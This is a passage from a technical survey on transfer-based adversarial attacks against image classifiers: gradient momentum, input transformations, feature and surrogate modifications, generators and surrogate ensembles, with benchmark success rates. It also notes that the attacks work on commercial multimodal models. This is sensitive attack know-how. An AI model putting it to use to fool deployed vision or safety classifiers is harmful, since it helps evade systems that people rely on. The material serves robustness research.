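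| Smoother surrogates transfer better | Overfitting and gradient alignment | Their loss depends less on the training sample |
| Transfer is best when surrogate and victim are both defended or both undefended | Shared features and gradient alignment | Adversarial training changes which features a network uses |
| Nakkiran's adversarial examples teach a new network nothing | None of these | They contain no pattern that predicts the label |

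## Generating transfer attacks from one surrogate

An attacker who has one surrogate and can't query the victim can improve the attack only by changing how the surrogate is used to generate the perturbation. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for this, usually testing each under their own conditions. Most of the figures below therefore come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which tested all these methods on the same images.

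Except where noted, they computed each attack on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs, using ten steps of 1.6/255 and a budget of 16/255. They then fed the altered images to three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defenses. Their average success rate covers these twelve models and ResNet-50 itself, so it includes one white-box result that is usually close to 100%.

The baseline, plain iterated FGSM, overfits the surrogate. It fooled VGG-16 on only 36.5% of the images, fewer than single-step FGSM did, and fooled the transformer ViT on 7.5%.

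Its short steps also leave part of the budget unused whenever a pixel's gradient changes sign. If the gradient is positive in seven steps and negative in three, the pixel changes by a total of 4 × 1.6/255, or 6.4/255. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information* (2024) recommends longer steps, which reach the full perturbation in fewer iterations.

The loop has four parts that an attacker can change. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, sort the attacks by which part they change. In the notation used here, each step is

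$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g^t)\big),\qquad g^t=\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T(x^t)),y\big)$$

where T is a transformation of the image, which the basic loop leaves out. The attacker can process the gradient g before taking its sign, choose a T, replace the loss ℓ or modify the surrogate f. A fifth group of attacks trains a second network to produce the perturbation and doesn't need the loop at all.

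### Steadier gradients

**Momentum** adds the earlier gradients to the current one:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^{t}+\frac{\nabla_x\ell(f(x^t),y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x^t),y)\|_1}$$

The program divides each gradient by the sum of its entries' absolute values, so that a step with a large gradient doesn't outweigh the others. The factor μ sets how quickly earlier gradients lose weight, and with μ = 1 they keep their full weight.

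In an image of two pixels with μ = 1, if the first gradient is (0.6, 0.2), its absolute entries add up to 0.8, so the normalized gradient is (0.75, 0.25) and both pixels get brighter by 1.6/255. If the second gradient is (0.45, −0.05), it normalizes to (0.9, −0.1), and the running total becomes (1.65, 0.15). Both entries are positive, so both pixels get brighter again, to 3.2/255 above their original values. Iterated FGSM would use only the sign of −0.05 for the second pixel and return it to its original value.

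With momentum, a brief, weak reversal in the gradient therefore doesn't change a pixel's direction. But if the third normalized gradient is −0.3 at the second pixel, the total falls to −0.15 and the pixel turns back. Momentum raised success on ViT from 7.5% to 14.5% with no extra gradient computations. Directions that persist over several steps seem less likely to be quirks of the surrogate, and pixels that keep moving in one direction use more of the budget. The benchmark doesn't separate these two effects.

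Momentum doesn't prevent overfitting entirely. Zhao and colleagues ran 23 attacks on 5,000 photographs, all with the same perturbation budget, for well over ten steps. The momentum attacks peaked within about ten steps, and running them longer could lower their success.

A variant called Nesterov momentum computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum would move the image next. In the benchmark, it did a little better than ordinary momentum. In the longer runs of Zhao and colleagues, it was better only in the early steps, and looking ahead along just the most recent gradient worked better than looking ahead along the whole accumulated sum.

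**Variance tuning** also samples images near the current one. It defines a correction V, the difference between the average gradient in the neighborhood and the gradient at the image itself:

$$V(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla_{x'}\ell(f(x'),y)\big]-\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)$$

The attacker adds V, the average gradient over sampled neighbors of an image minus the gradient at the image itself, to the current gradient before updating the momentum. If V is computed at the current image x, the sum is the average gradient over the neighborhood of x. Averaging largely cancels sharp local changes in the surrogate's gradient, but each step needs one gradient per sampled neighbor.

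**Flat maxima** are regions where the loss is high at the chosen image and stays high around it. They matter for transfer because the victim's loss probably peaks in a slightly different place. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5 − 50u² near one maximum and 4 − 2u² near another, where u is the displacement from each maximum along some direction, and the victim's loss has the same shapes shifted by 0.3. The victim's loss is then 5 − 50 × 0.09 = 0.5 at the surrogate's first maximum and 4 − 2 × 0.09 = 3.82 at its second, so the flatter maximum is the better choice even though the surrogate's loss is lower there.

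Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the method of *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022), looks for such regions by maximizing the loss at the worst nearby point:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta+n),y\big)$$

The inner search finds the small change n that most reduces the loss, and the outer search must then raise the loss with n applied.

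Another method, PGN, penalizes the length of the gradient, since the loss is flat where the gradient is short. It maximizes ℓ − λ‖∇ℓ‖. Differentiating the penalty involves the matrix of second derivatives, which has more than 22 billion entries for a 224 × 224 color image. PGN approximates its effect by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Write $\hat g$ for the gradient scaled to length 1 and r for a short distance. The search direction then becomes

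$$(1-b)\,\nabla\ell(x^t)+b\,\nabla\ell(x^t-r\hat g),\qquad b=\lambda/r$$

This is a weighted average of the gradient at the image and the gradient a short step back. MEF, the strongest attack in this group, approximates the worst case by sampling nearby images and saves time by reusing gradients between the inner and outer searches.

| Attack | Change to the gradient | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
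| Iterated FGSM | None | 36.5% | 7.5% | 27.7% |
| Momentum | Adds earlier gradients | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| Nesterov momentum | Computes the gradient one step ahead | 66.5% | 15.4% | 40.0% |
| Variance tuning | Averages over neighbors | 70.8% | 31.9% | 52.7% |
| RAP | Uses the worst neighbor | 87.8% | 23.8% | 53.6% |
| PGN | Penalizes long gradients | 88.7% | 50.1% | 70.6% |
| MEF | Samples neighbors to find the worst | 95.3% | 68.4% | 77.5% |

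These results fit the idea that flat maxima transfer better, but they don't prove it. PGN and MEF also combine gradients from several points, and variance tuning improved transfer by doing this without explicitly searching for flatness.

*Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) focuses on the starting perturbation, which most of these methods do not address. It argues that the usual approach of optimizing a single variable ignores how the parts of the problem interact.

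### Transformed copies of the image

Training programs often crop, shift or recolor their images so that a network learns the object rather than the exact pixels. Input-transformation attacks do the same for the perturbation. At each step the attacker applies random transformations to the current image and averages the gradients:

$$g^t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T_j(x^t)),y\big)$$

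Attackers use the same average against randomized defenses, but here the attacker adds the randomness. All the attacks of this kind in the benchmark also use momentum.

**Resizing and padding (DI).** With probability p, the program resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size; otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. A perturbation that depends on exact alignment with the surrogate's filters stops working on the resized copy, so the search favors perturbations that still work after resizing. Gu and colleagues report that transfer improves as p increases.

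**Translation (TI).** The perturbation should also work when the image shifts by a few pixels, partly because different networks rely on different regions of an image. Computing a gradient for every shift would be expensive, so the method assumes that a small shift hardly changes the gradient. Mapped back to the original position, the gradients of the shifted copies are then shifted versions of one gradient, and their weighted average is simply that gradient after blurring. The attacker computes one gradient and smooths it with a kernel W:

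$$g^t=W*\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^t),y)$$

In Wang and colleagues' tests, this was barely better than momentum on undefended networks, and it was worse on MobileNet-v2 (46.9% versus 53.4%). It helped against several of the defenses.

**Scaling (SI).** The attacker averages the gradient over copies of the image with every pixel divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on. The network's loss is usually about the same on each copy. Apart from any normalization of the input, halving the pixels has the same effect as halving the weights of the network's first layer, so each copy acts like a slightly different surrogate.

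**Admix** mixes a small portion of an image from another class into each copy, so the gradient also reflects features of that class. When Zhao and colleagues gave the five input attacks they tested the same number of copies, DI came first and Admix last. They also found that DI's resizing and padding changed the network's top class score far more than the other transformations did, and they attribute DI's success to this greater variety.

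**Block shuffling (BSR).** BSR cuts the image into blocks, shuffles them and rotates each one slightly. Networks attend to different parts of an object, and the shuffled copies spread the surrogate's attention more evenly. The related method SIA applies a different random transformation to each block.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
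| TI | 57.9% | 15.3% | 38.8% |
| SI | 70.2% | 24.5% | 47.9% |
| DI | 71.0% | 27.5% | 49.6% |
| Admix | 79.9% | 32.5% | 56.6% |
| SIA | 94.3% | 50.0% | 71.1% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 54.3% | 74.0% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 90.6% | 91.2% |

More variety helps up to a point. Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this with a transformation of adjustable strength. Their attack, PIA, moves the corners of the image at random, as if the photo had been taken from a different position. They generated adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and averaged the success rate over eight undefended networks, including ResNet-50 itself.

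When all four corners moved together, which only shifts the image, the attack succeeded on 73.6% of images. When each corner moved independently, the rate was 80.7%. A mixture of simple and complex movements had the highest rate, 82.9%. The success rate rose from 76.2% to 82.9% as the largest movement grew from 5% to 30% of the image's width, then fell to 78.1% at 45%.

Irregular distortions were less effective than the perspective change. Against the transformer ConViT, the perspective change succeeded on 49.3% of images, a flexible bending of the image on 37.5%, an elastic warp on 23.0%, and momentum alone on 13.7%. Liang and colleagues suggest that severe warping makes the gradient unreliable. Elastic warping can still be effective, since DeCoWA, which constrains the warp, averaged 74.4% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, slightly higher than block shuffling.

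An attack can also learn which transformations to use. *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024) introduced L2T, which learns which combination of transformations to apply at each step, and argues that learned transformations produce more varied images than fixed ones. But learning doesn't always help. ATTA, an earlier method, trains a network to find the transformation that best cancels the perturbation, then makes the perturbation survive it. It averaged 40.2% in the benchmark, below plain resizing and padding.

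The strongest attack, OPS, combines transformations with the neighborhood sampling described above. In outline, it averages gradients over many transformations $T_j$ and many small random changes $n_j$:

$$g^t=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(T_j(x^t+n_j)),y\big)$$

OPS averaged 91.2% across all thirteen systems, including the five defenses. Liang and colleagues ran OPS separately and obtained 93.2% over their eight undefended networks, so the high figure doesn't depend on one group's code. Both tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that at 4/255, OPS transferred between ordinary networks on only 14.3% of images.

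### Attacking features instead of the final answer

The last layers of a network turn general features into scores for particular classes, and different networks do this in different ways. The features in the middle layers tend to be more alike. Feature attacks therefore replace the cross-entropy loss with a measure of how much the perturbation changes some intermediate layer l:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ d\big(f_l(x+\delta),\,f_l(x)\big)$$

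where $f_l(x)$ is the list of feature values at that layer and d is a distance, such as L2.

Zhao and colleagues tried several layers of a ResNet and found that a middle layer worked best and the last layer worked much worse. The early layers respond mainly to colors and textures, and the last layer is too specific to the network. A plain feature distance isn't enough. The AA attack, which uses only this distance, fooled DenseNet-121 on 61.8% of images, while PGD with ordinary cross-entropy fooled it on 79.6%.

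One weakness is that a distance treats all changes alike. Suppose a feature for "fur" has the value 3 in a photograph of a dog. Lowering it to 1 and raising it to 5 change the distance equally, but raising it probably makes the correct answer more secure. Feature importance-aware attack (FIA) gives each feature k a weight $w_k$ that reflects how strongly it supports the correct class, then minimizes the weighted sum

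$$\sum_k w_k\,f_{l,k}(x+\delta)$$

If "fur" has weight 0.5 and value 3, and "wheels" has weight −0.2 and value 1, their weighted sum is 1.3. Lowering "fur" to 1 and raising "wheels" to 2 both push the network away from "dog", and together they reduce the sum to 0.1.

FIA computes the weights from gradients of the surrogate's output with respect to the features. A single gradient would contain the surrogate's quirks, so FIA averages the gradients over many copies of the image, each with random parts hidden. Features that support the right answer no matter which parts are hidden are more likely to belong to the object itself.

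Many later methods keep this framework and improve the weights. BFA uses the intermediate images from an ordinary iterated attack to separate features specific to the surrogate from those that other networks probably share. It fooled VGG-16 on 94.1% of images and ViT on 52.7%, and averaged 71.6%. P2FA perturbs the important features directly, then searches for pixels that would produce the perturbed features. It fooled VGG-16 more often than BFA did (97.9%) and ViT less often (43.7%), and averaged 69.3%.

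### Modifying the surrogate

An attacker can alter their own surrogate freely, even in ways that make it useless as a classifier. Some alterations affect only the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and leave the network's outputs unchanged.

ResNet-50 consists of blocks that each add a correction $r_k$ to their input, $z_{k+1}=z_k+r_k(z_k)$. The direct path for $z_k$ is a skip connection, and it contributes the 1 in the derivative of the block. The skip gradient method (SGM) gives this path more influence by shrinking the other term, for instance with a factor γ below 1:

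$$\frac{\partial z_{k+1}}{\partial z_k}\;\rightarrow\;1+\gamma\,r_k'(z_k)$$

The chain rule multiplies these derivatives over all the blocks. With γ = 0.5, the part of the gradient that passes through one correction is halved, and the part that passes through five is multiplied by 1/32. The gradient then comes mainly from short paths through the network, which probably depend less on details of the network's deep layers.

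Other methods change how the gradient passes back through the activation function. ResNet-50 uses ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Its derivative is zero for negative values, which blocks the gradient. LinBP skips the ReLU in the backward pass, as if the layers were linear. BPA instead uses the derivative of SiLU, a smooth function with a similar shape, much as BPDA substitutes a derivative to attack defenses that block the gradient. For a unit with the value −0.5, ReLU passes back none of the gradient, while SiLU's derivative passes back about 26% of it. BPA also smooths the max-pooling layer, where the ordinary gradient reaches only the largest value in each patch.

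| Change to ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (momentum only) | 57.9% | 14.5% | 38.3% |
| SGM | 73.2% | 18.9% | 46.5% |
| LinBP | 87.7% | 18.9% | 46.6% |
| BPA | 96.9% | 41.4% | 66.5% |
| LLTA | 96.6% | 45.7% | 68.7% |
| AWT | 91.5% | 60.0% | 74.4% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |

*Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (2021) explains that transforming the image keeps the perturbation from fitting particular patterns in the data, and that varying the surrogate keeps it from fitting one network. Its method, LLTA, does both by resizing the image at random and varying how much gradient flows through the surrogate's skip connections.

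DRA and AWT change the surrogate's parameters. AWT adjusts them while the attack runs, using the adversarial examples, to make the loss smoother and its maxima flatter. DRA fine-tunes the network beforehand, adding a term to its training loss:

$$\Big\|\nabla_x\log p_f(y\mid x)-\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)\Big\|$$

Here $p_f(y\mid x)$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and $p(x\mid y)$ describes how common an image is among real images of that class. The second gradient points towards more typical images of the class, such as a more typical dog. Nobody knows $p(x\mid y)$ exactly, so the training must use an estimate.

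If the term is small, the network's own gradient points the same way, and an attack that moves against it makes the photograph less typical of dogs. That change should affect any network trained on photographs of dogs, whatever its architecture. This would explain DRA's high success rate on ViT. DRA was also one of the few methods that did well against the adversarially trained network, with a success rate of 70.8%.

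A surrogate can produce attacks that transfer well even if it classifies clean images poorly. IAA modifies the surrogate by replacing ReLU with a smooth function and rescaling the residual branches, using the settings whose attacks transfer best. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the modified ResNet-50 classified 34.9% of clean images correctly, but attacks computed on it fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.5% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD on the unmodified network.

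A vision transformer needs different changes because it has no convolutional filters. It turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers called a token, and its attention layers mix information between tokens. The benchmark tests several attacks that use ViT as the surrogate and change how gradients flow between tokens.

| Change to ViT | Swin | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
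| PNAPA: ignores gradients through attention, drops random patches | 64.2% | 69.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| TGR: shrinks token gradients, removes extreme values | 75.1% | 80.3% | 57.9% | 61.7% |
| ATT: adapts the scaling in each layer, drops selected patches | 81.6% | 79.7% | 61.1% | 63.9% |
| LL2S: varies attention and tokens at random, adjusts during the attack | 92.7% | 90.1% | 76.8% | 75.6% |

Wang and colleagues don't list results for an ordinary momentum attack computed on ViT, so we can use these figures to rank the four methods but not to tell how much each improves on the basic loop.

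### Trained generators

All the attacks above repeat their computation for every image. A generator is a network G that takes an image and returns an altered version in one pass. The attacker trains it against a fixed surrogate by adjusting its parameters θ to raise the average loss over many images:

$$\max_\theta\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\mathrm{Clip}_\varepsilon(G_\theta(x_i))),\,y_i\big)$$

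The attacker can use the same trained generator with different perturbation budgets because the clipping step comes after the generator. Unlike a universal perturbation, the generator's output depends on what the image shows. After training, the attacker can perturb a new image without computing a gradient or using the surrogate.

LTP, the best generator in the benchmark, had an average success rate of 75.1%. It fooled VGG-16 on 99.8% of images and ViT on 53.5%. Apart from OPS, the best iterated attacks that leave the surrogate unchanged had similar averages. LTP combines a generator with a feature attack, because its training loss uses the distance between the features of the clean and altered images. CDTP, which uses a loss on the final output instead, averaged 69.6%.

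Zhao and colleagues also conclude that feature losses work better for generators, but their results at 16/255 are less clear. GAPF, which uses a feature loss, did best on three of their four undefended victims. BIA, which also uses a feature loss, did worse than the output-based CDA on all four. On ViT, CDA reached 82.1%, compared with 72.5% for GAPF and 50.3% for BIA.

Comparisons between generators and the other attacks are rough because not all the generators seem to have been trained against ResNet-50. Three of the seven in the benchmark fooled VGG-16 on about 90% of images but ResNet-50 on only about 70%, and one generator, DSVA, uses features from two other networks.

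### Success and computing cost

Averaging over transformed copies multiplies the computation an attack needs. Liang and colleagues ran several attacks for ten steps each on the same graphics card, an RTX 3090, and timed them. The success rates are again averages over eight undefended networks, including the surrogate.

| Attack | Copies per step | Seconds per image | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
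| BSR | 20 | 0.73 | 77.1% |
| PIA | 20 | 0.74 | 82.9% |
| SIA | 20 | 0.82 | 76.0% |
| PIA-Mix (PIA with another transformation) | 20 | 0.96 | 85.5% |
| OPS | 200 | 6.31 | 93.2% |
| L2T | Up to 225 | 8.13 | 90.9% |

OPS needs 2,000 gradient computations per image, and L2T takes more computation and succeeds less often. OPS takes about six seconds per image on this card, which hardly matters to an attacker with a single image. Running it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet would take about 88 hours, compared with about 10 for BSR.

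The extra computation helps mainly on victims that differ a lot from the surrogate. OPS raised the success rate from BSR's 95.5% to 99.3% on Inception-v3, but from 40.6% to 82.7% on ConViT. Part of this gain may come from using ten times as many copies, since Zhao and colleagues found that every input attack they tested improved with more copies.

Changes to the surrogate can require much less computation per image. SGM and LinBP alter the backward pass and need no additional gradients. DRA requires one round of fine-tuning, after which the attacker can run the ordinary momentum loop, with ten gradient computations per image. Its average of 86.4% in the benchmark was second only to OPS. A generator needs even less computation for each new image, but the attacker must train it first.

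An attacker can also combine methods from different groups. Liang and colleagues added resizing and translation to PIA-Mix, which raised its average from 85.5% to 87.9%. Adding the perspective change to OPS improved it by one percentage point with almost no extra computation.

Newer attacks often perform worse than older ones of the same kind. The averages below come from the benchmark, and each attack is listed with the year it appeared at a conference or in a journal.

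| Group | Newer attack | Average | Older attack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | AdaMSI-FGM (2024) | 39.9% | Variance tuning (2021) | 52.7% |
| Input | MaskBlock (2025) | 41.8% | DEM, several resized copies (2020) | 68.1% |
| Surrogate | ANA (2025) | 38.2% | SGM (2020) | 46.5% |
| Generator | DSVA (2025) | 58.5% | LTP (2021) | 75.1% |

Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons in the original papers. Many developers did not compare their methods with the strongest earlier ones of the same kind, and some compared input transformations only with gradient methods, which are usually weaker.

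The benchmark's fixed settings may also disadvantage some attacks. In the benchmark, FIA fooled ViT on 12.6% of images, a lower rate than momentum alone. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which allowed more steps, FIA fooled ViT on 61.8%, about twice the rate of momentum.

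## Several surrogates, chosen target labels and a few queries

An attacker who holds several networks can compute one perturbation that fools all of them. Such a perturbation must rely mostly on weaknesses the networks share, and an unseen victim is more likely to have those weaknesses than ones found in only one network.

### Three ways to average

In a targeted attack on N surrogates, with target label t and weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the attacker can minimize any of these losses:

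$$-\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,p_i,\qquad \ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,z_i,\;t\Big),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),t\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to the target label, and $z_i$ is that surrogate's list of logits. The first formula averages probabilities, the second averages logits, and the third averages losses. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) introduced the first, and Wang and colleagues credit the other two to Dong and colleagues (2018).

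The formulas differ in how they treat a surrogate that the attack has not yet fooled. Suppose one surrogate already gives the target label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001. The average probability is 0.45, so the first loss, which uses this average, is already low at 0.80. Its gradient with respect to each network's target logit is proportional to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which is 0.09 for the first network and 0.001 for the second. The attack therefore spends nearly all its effort on the network it has already fooled. With averaged losses, the factor is $1-p_i$, or 0.1 and 0.999, so the attack concentrates on the other network. If the attack averages logits instead, a network whose logits happen to be ten times larger than the others' dominates the sum.

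*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022) got its best results by averaging the surrogate networks' losses. This method also works for tasks such as object detection, because it needs only a loss from each network.

### When the gradients conflict

Simple averaging has a cost, which a small model makes visible. Suppose that every surrogate's gradient has length 1, and that any two of them have the same cosine c. The average of N such gradients has length

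$$r=\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

and r is also the cosine between the average and each surrogate's own gradient. If the victim's gradient has cosine c with every surrogate's, its cosine with the average is c/r. With c = 0.2, an arbitrary value for illustration, the numbers are:

| Surrogates | Cosine with each surrogate | Cosine with the victim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
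| 20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| 64 | 0.46 | 0.43 |

The parts on which the surrogates disagree cancel, leaving the shared part. To first order, the effect on the victim more than doubles, and most of the gain comes from the first 20 surrogates. But each step now makes less than half the progress on any one surrogate. If c is zero, the combined direction from 64 surrogates has a cosine of only 0.125 with each one, and its alignment with the victim doesn't improve. Real networks may be closer to that case, since the 2026 study of robust networks described earlier found cosines near zero between the gradient maps of ordinary networks.

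Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect with up to 30 surrogates. Under an ordinary momentum attack, the average gradient shrank towards zero as they added surrogates. They describe the result as complete stagnation, which seems too strong. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient can still change the image. In their own tests, the momentum attack kept improving with more surrogates, though less than attacks designed to reduce the conflict between the surrogates' gradients.

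One such attack, the common weakness attack (CWA), approximates the loss around the nearest minimum $m_i$ of each surrogate:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_i(m_i),t\big)+\tfrac12\,(x-m_i)^{\top}H_i\,(x-m_i)\Big]$$

where x is now the altered image and $H_i$ is the curvature of surrogate i's loss. The second term is small if the surrogates' minima are close together or if the loss around them is flat, and CWA pursues both. In one dimension, a curvature of 8 and a distance of 0.5 add 1 to the loss. Halving the curvature cuts this to 0.5, and halving the distance cuts it to 0.25. Within each step the program visits the surrogates in turn, moving the image slightly after each one, and then uses the total displacement as its direction.

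SVRE instead corrects the average gradient using the variation between surrogates. AdaEA changes each surrogate's weight in the ensemble during the attack and reduces the differences between the surrogates' gradients. SMER attacks small random groups of surrogates and learns the ensemble weights by reinforcement learning.

Other methods produce many surrogates from one network, so the attacker doesn't have to find or train each one separately. Ghost switches off random units and alters the skip connections, which gives a slightly different network each time. LGV trains the network a little longer at a high learning rate and saves several sets of weights along the way. MBA fine-tunes the network once to estimate a distribution over plausible nearby parameter values, then samples networks from it.

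### Ensembles in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues compared these methods using the same images and 16/255 budget as in their single-surrogate tests. Their surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The overall average includes these four models as targets, so the table also gives the average over the four vision transformers, which were not surrogates. The first row repeats the result for the single-surrogate momentum attack.

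| Attack | Four transformers | Adversarially trained network | All thirteen systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum on ResNet-50 alone | 22.8% | 40.6% | 38.3% |
| Plain averaging | 54.4% | 43.4% | 66.8% |
| AdaEA | 54.1% | 43.5% | 67.1% |
| SVRE | 54.2% | 43.8% | 66.2% |
| SMER | 55.3% | 43.0% | 65.3% |
| CWA | 39.7% | 43.9% | 59.7% |
| Ghost | 24.7% | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| LGV | 44.6% | 44.6% | 58.8% |
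| MBA | 71.0% | 48.6% | 74.1% |

Adding three surrogates more than doubled the success rate on transformers, even though all the surrogates were convolutional. Methods for reducing conflict between surrogates added almost nothing further. Wang and colleagues conclude that adaptive weights and gradient corrections beat plain averaging, citing AdaEA, SVRE, CWA and SMER. Of these four, only AdaEA had a higher overall success rate than plain averaging, by 0.3 points. Four surrogates may be too few for the conflict to matter much.

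Ghost and LGV were probably at a disadvantage. Ghost seems to have used ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. It fooled Inception-v3 on only 51.6% of images, which would be strangely low if Inception-v3 had also been a surrogate.

A better attack can also help more than extra surrogates. OPS, the strongest single-surrogate method, averaged 94.8% on the same four transformers using only ResNet-50. An attacker could combine a better attack with extra surrogates, but the benchmark doesn't test combinations. *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations* (Li et al., 2025) also reports beating ensembles with one surrogate, by varying its parameters and internal features during the attack. The reported gain over the best earlier method is 19.1 percentage points.

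### Does success keep growing with more surrogates?

Most ensemble studies use a handful of networks. Liu and colleagues used up to 64, on the reasoning that surrogates are to a transfer attack what training examples are to a network. They ran targeted attacks as follows:

- The surrogates were 64 public image classifiers, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers. For each ensemble size, from 1 to 64 in doublings, they picked the members at random.
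- The seven victims included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks, none of them from the surrogates' families.
- The inputs were 100 photographs, each with five target labels: cat, car, ship, deer and bird.
- The attack was CWA combined with random changes to the image's frequencies. It ran for 40 steps at an L∞ budget of 8/255.

With T for the number of surrogates, they fitted the attack success rate (ASR) by a straight line in the logarithm of T:

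$$\text{ASR}=\alpha\log T+C$$

C is the success rate with one surrogate, and it varies with the attack's settings, the victim and the target label. The slope α sets how much each doubling of the number of surrogates adds. Liu and colleagues report that α depends only on the victim's architecture for a given target label, and that scaling up improved success against ordinary classifiers by over 30%. In a separate comparison under the same settings, with "car" as the target, the attack succeeded on 65% of images against Swin-v2, 58% against ConvNeXt and 79% against ResNeXt-50.

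Suppose, for illustration, that C is 15% and each doubling adds 10 points. The second surrogate then adds 10 points, but going from 32 to 64 takes 32 more surrogates to gain another 10, or about 0.3 points each. Computation grows in proportion to T, so each further 10 points takes twice as much additional computation as the previous 10.

The line also can't continue past about 362 surrogates, where it reaches 100%. The last row of the table below shows an S-shaped curve that matches the line at 1 and 64 surrogates but levels off below 100%.

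| Surrogates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 15% | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 95% | 115% |
| S-shaped curve | 15% | 22% | 31% | 42% | 54% | 65% | 75% | 89% | 95% |

The two never differ by more than about four points for up to 64 surrogates. Liu and colleagues report mean squared errors of 0.0023 to 0.0040 for their fits, depending on the target label. The square roots are 0.048 and 0.063, so the lines typically miss the measured success rates by five or six points. It is hard to tell a straight line from a gentle S-curve in data this noisy. Part of the noise comes from the small image set, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of five points when measured on 100 images.

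Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget for untargeted attacks to 2/255, because at larger budgets the success rate quickly reached 100% and the trend disappeared.

Their theory doesn't predict the straight line either. They prove that if the surrogates are independent draws from one distribution of networks, the expected loss on that distribution approaches its best possible value at a rate of 1/T, where T is the number of surrogates. Each doubling of T then halves the remaining gap, so the loss improves by less each time, whereas on the fitted line each doubling raises the success rate by the same amount. They acknowledge that the theorem has no direct connection to the measured curve.

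The 64 surrogates are not independent draws. Eight are RegNets, seven are VGGs, and all but two have the standard ImageNet training. A second VGG probably adds less than a network from a different family, so the effective number of surrogates is below 64. The victims were also trained on ImageNet, so the line might be flatter for a victim trained on other data.

The rising trend looks solid over this range. It also appeared on six defended classifiers. Using many surrogates improved success by more than 20% on two adversarially trained networks, more than 30% on a diffusion-based purifier and more than 70% on an older denoiser. However, the two adversarially trained networks use methods from 2016 and 2017, and one was trained on single-step FGSM examples, a weak form of the defense. Success rates against three open multimodal models started similarly low but rose at very different rates as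 surrogates were added. The group also found the trend on commercial multimodal models, using 12 image encoders as surrogates.

### Why a chosen label transfers less often

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeds if the victim outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, even if the surrogate outputs a different wrong label. A targeted attack works only if the perturbation makes both networks output the same chosen label, which is a much stricter condition. Cai and colleagues cite success rates of up to 87.9% for untargeted transfer with a momentum attack and about 20% at best for targeted transfer.

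*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports an early test on Clarifai.com, a commercial image-labeling service. Of the targeted examples made on an ensemble, 76% led the service to return labels unrelated to the picture, but only 18% led it to return a label close to the intended one. Examples made on VGG-16 alone produced unrelated labels 57% of the time.

Two common changes to the attack help with targeted transfer, a different loss and many more steps. The cross-entropy gradient for a target label t is

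$$\nabla_x\ell=-(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla_x z_t-\sum_{i\neq t}q_i\,\nabla_x z_i\Big],\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i}{1-p_t}$$

The factor $1-p_t$ shrinks as the surrogate's confidence in the target label rises. This weakness of cross-entropy also hampers white-box attacks on very confident networks. A sign-based attack is unaffected until the gradient rounds to zero, but the second term in the brackets may cause a problem earlier, because it lowers the surrogate's scores for the labels that still compete most strongly with the target, and the victim may have different competing labels.

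The logit loss is $-z_t$. Its gradient has no factor that shrinks as the surrogate becomes more confident in the target label, and no term for the other labels, so the attack keeps raising the target's logit long after the surrogate predicts the target. This gives the target a margin that may persist on another network. It would also explain why targeted attacks often run for about 300 steps, while untargeted ones usually run for ten. Ten steps are enough for a pixel to reach the edge of its allowed range, and the remaining steps adjust the pattern within the budget. With cross-entropy, those later steps may add little.

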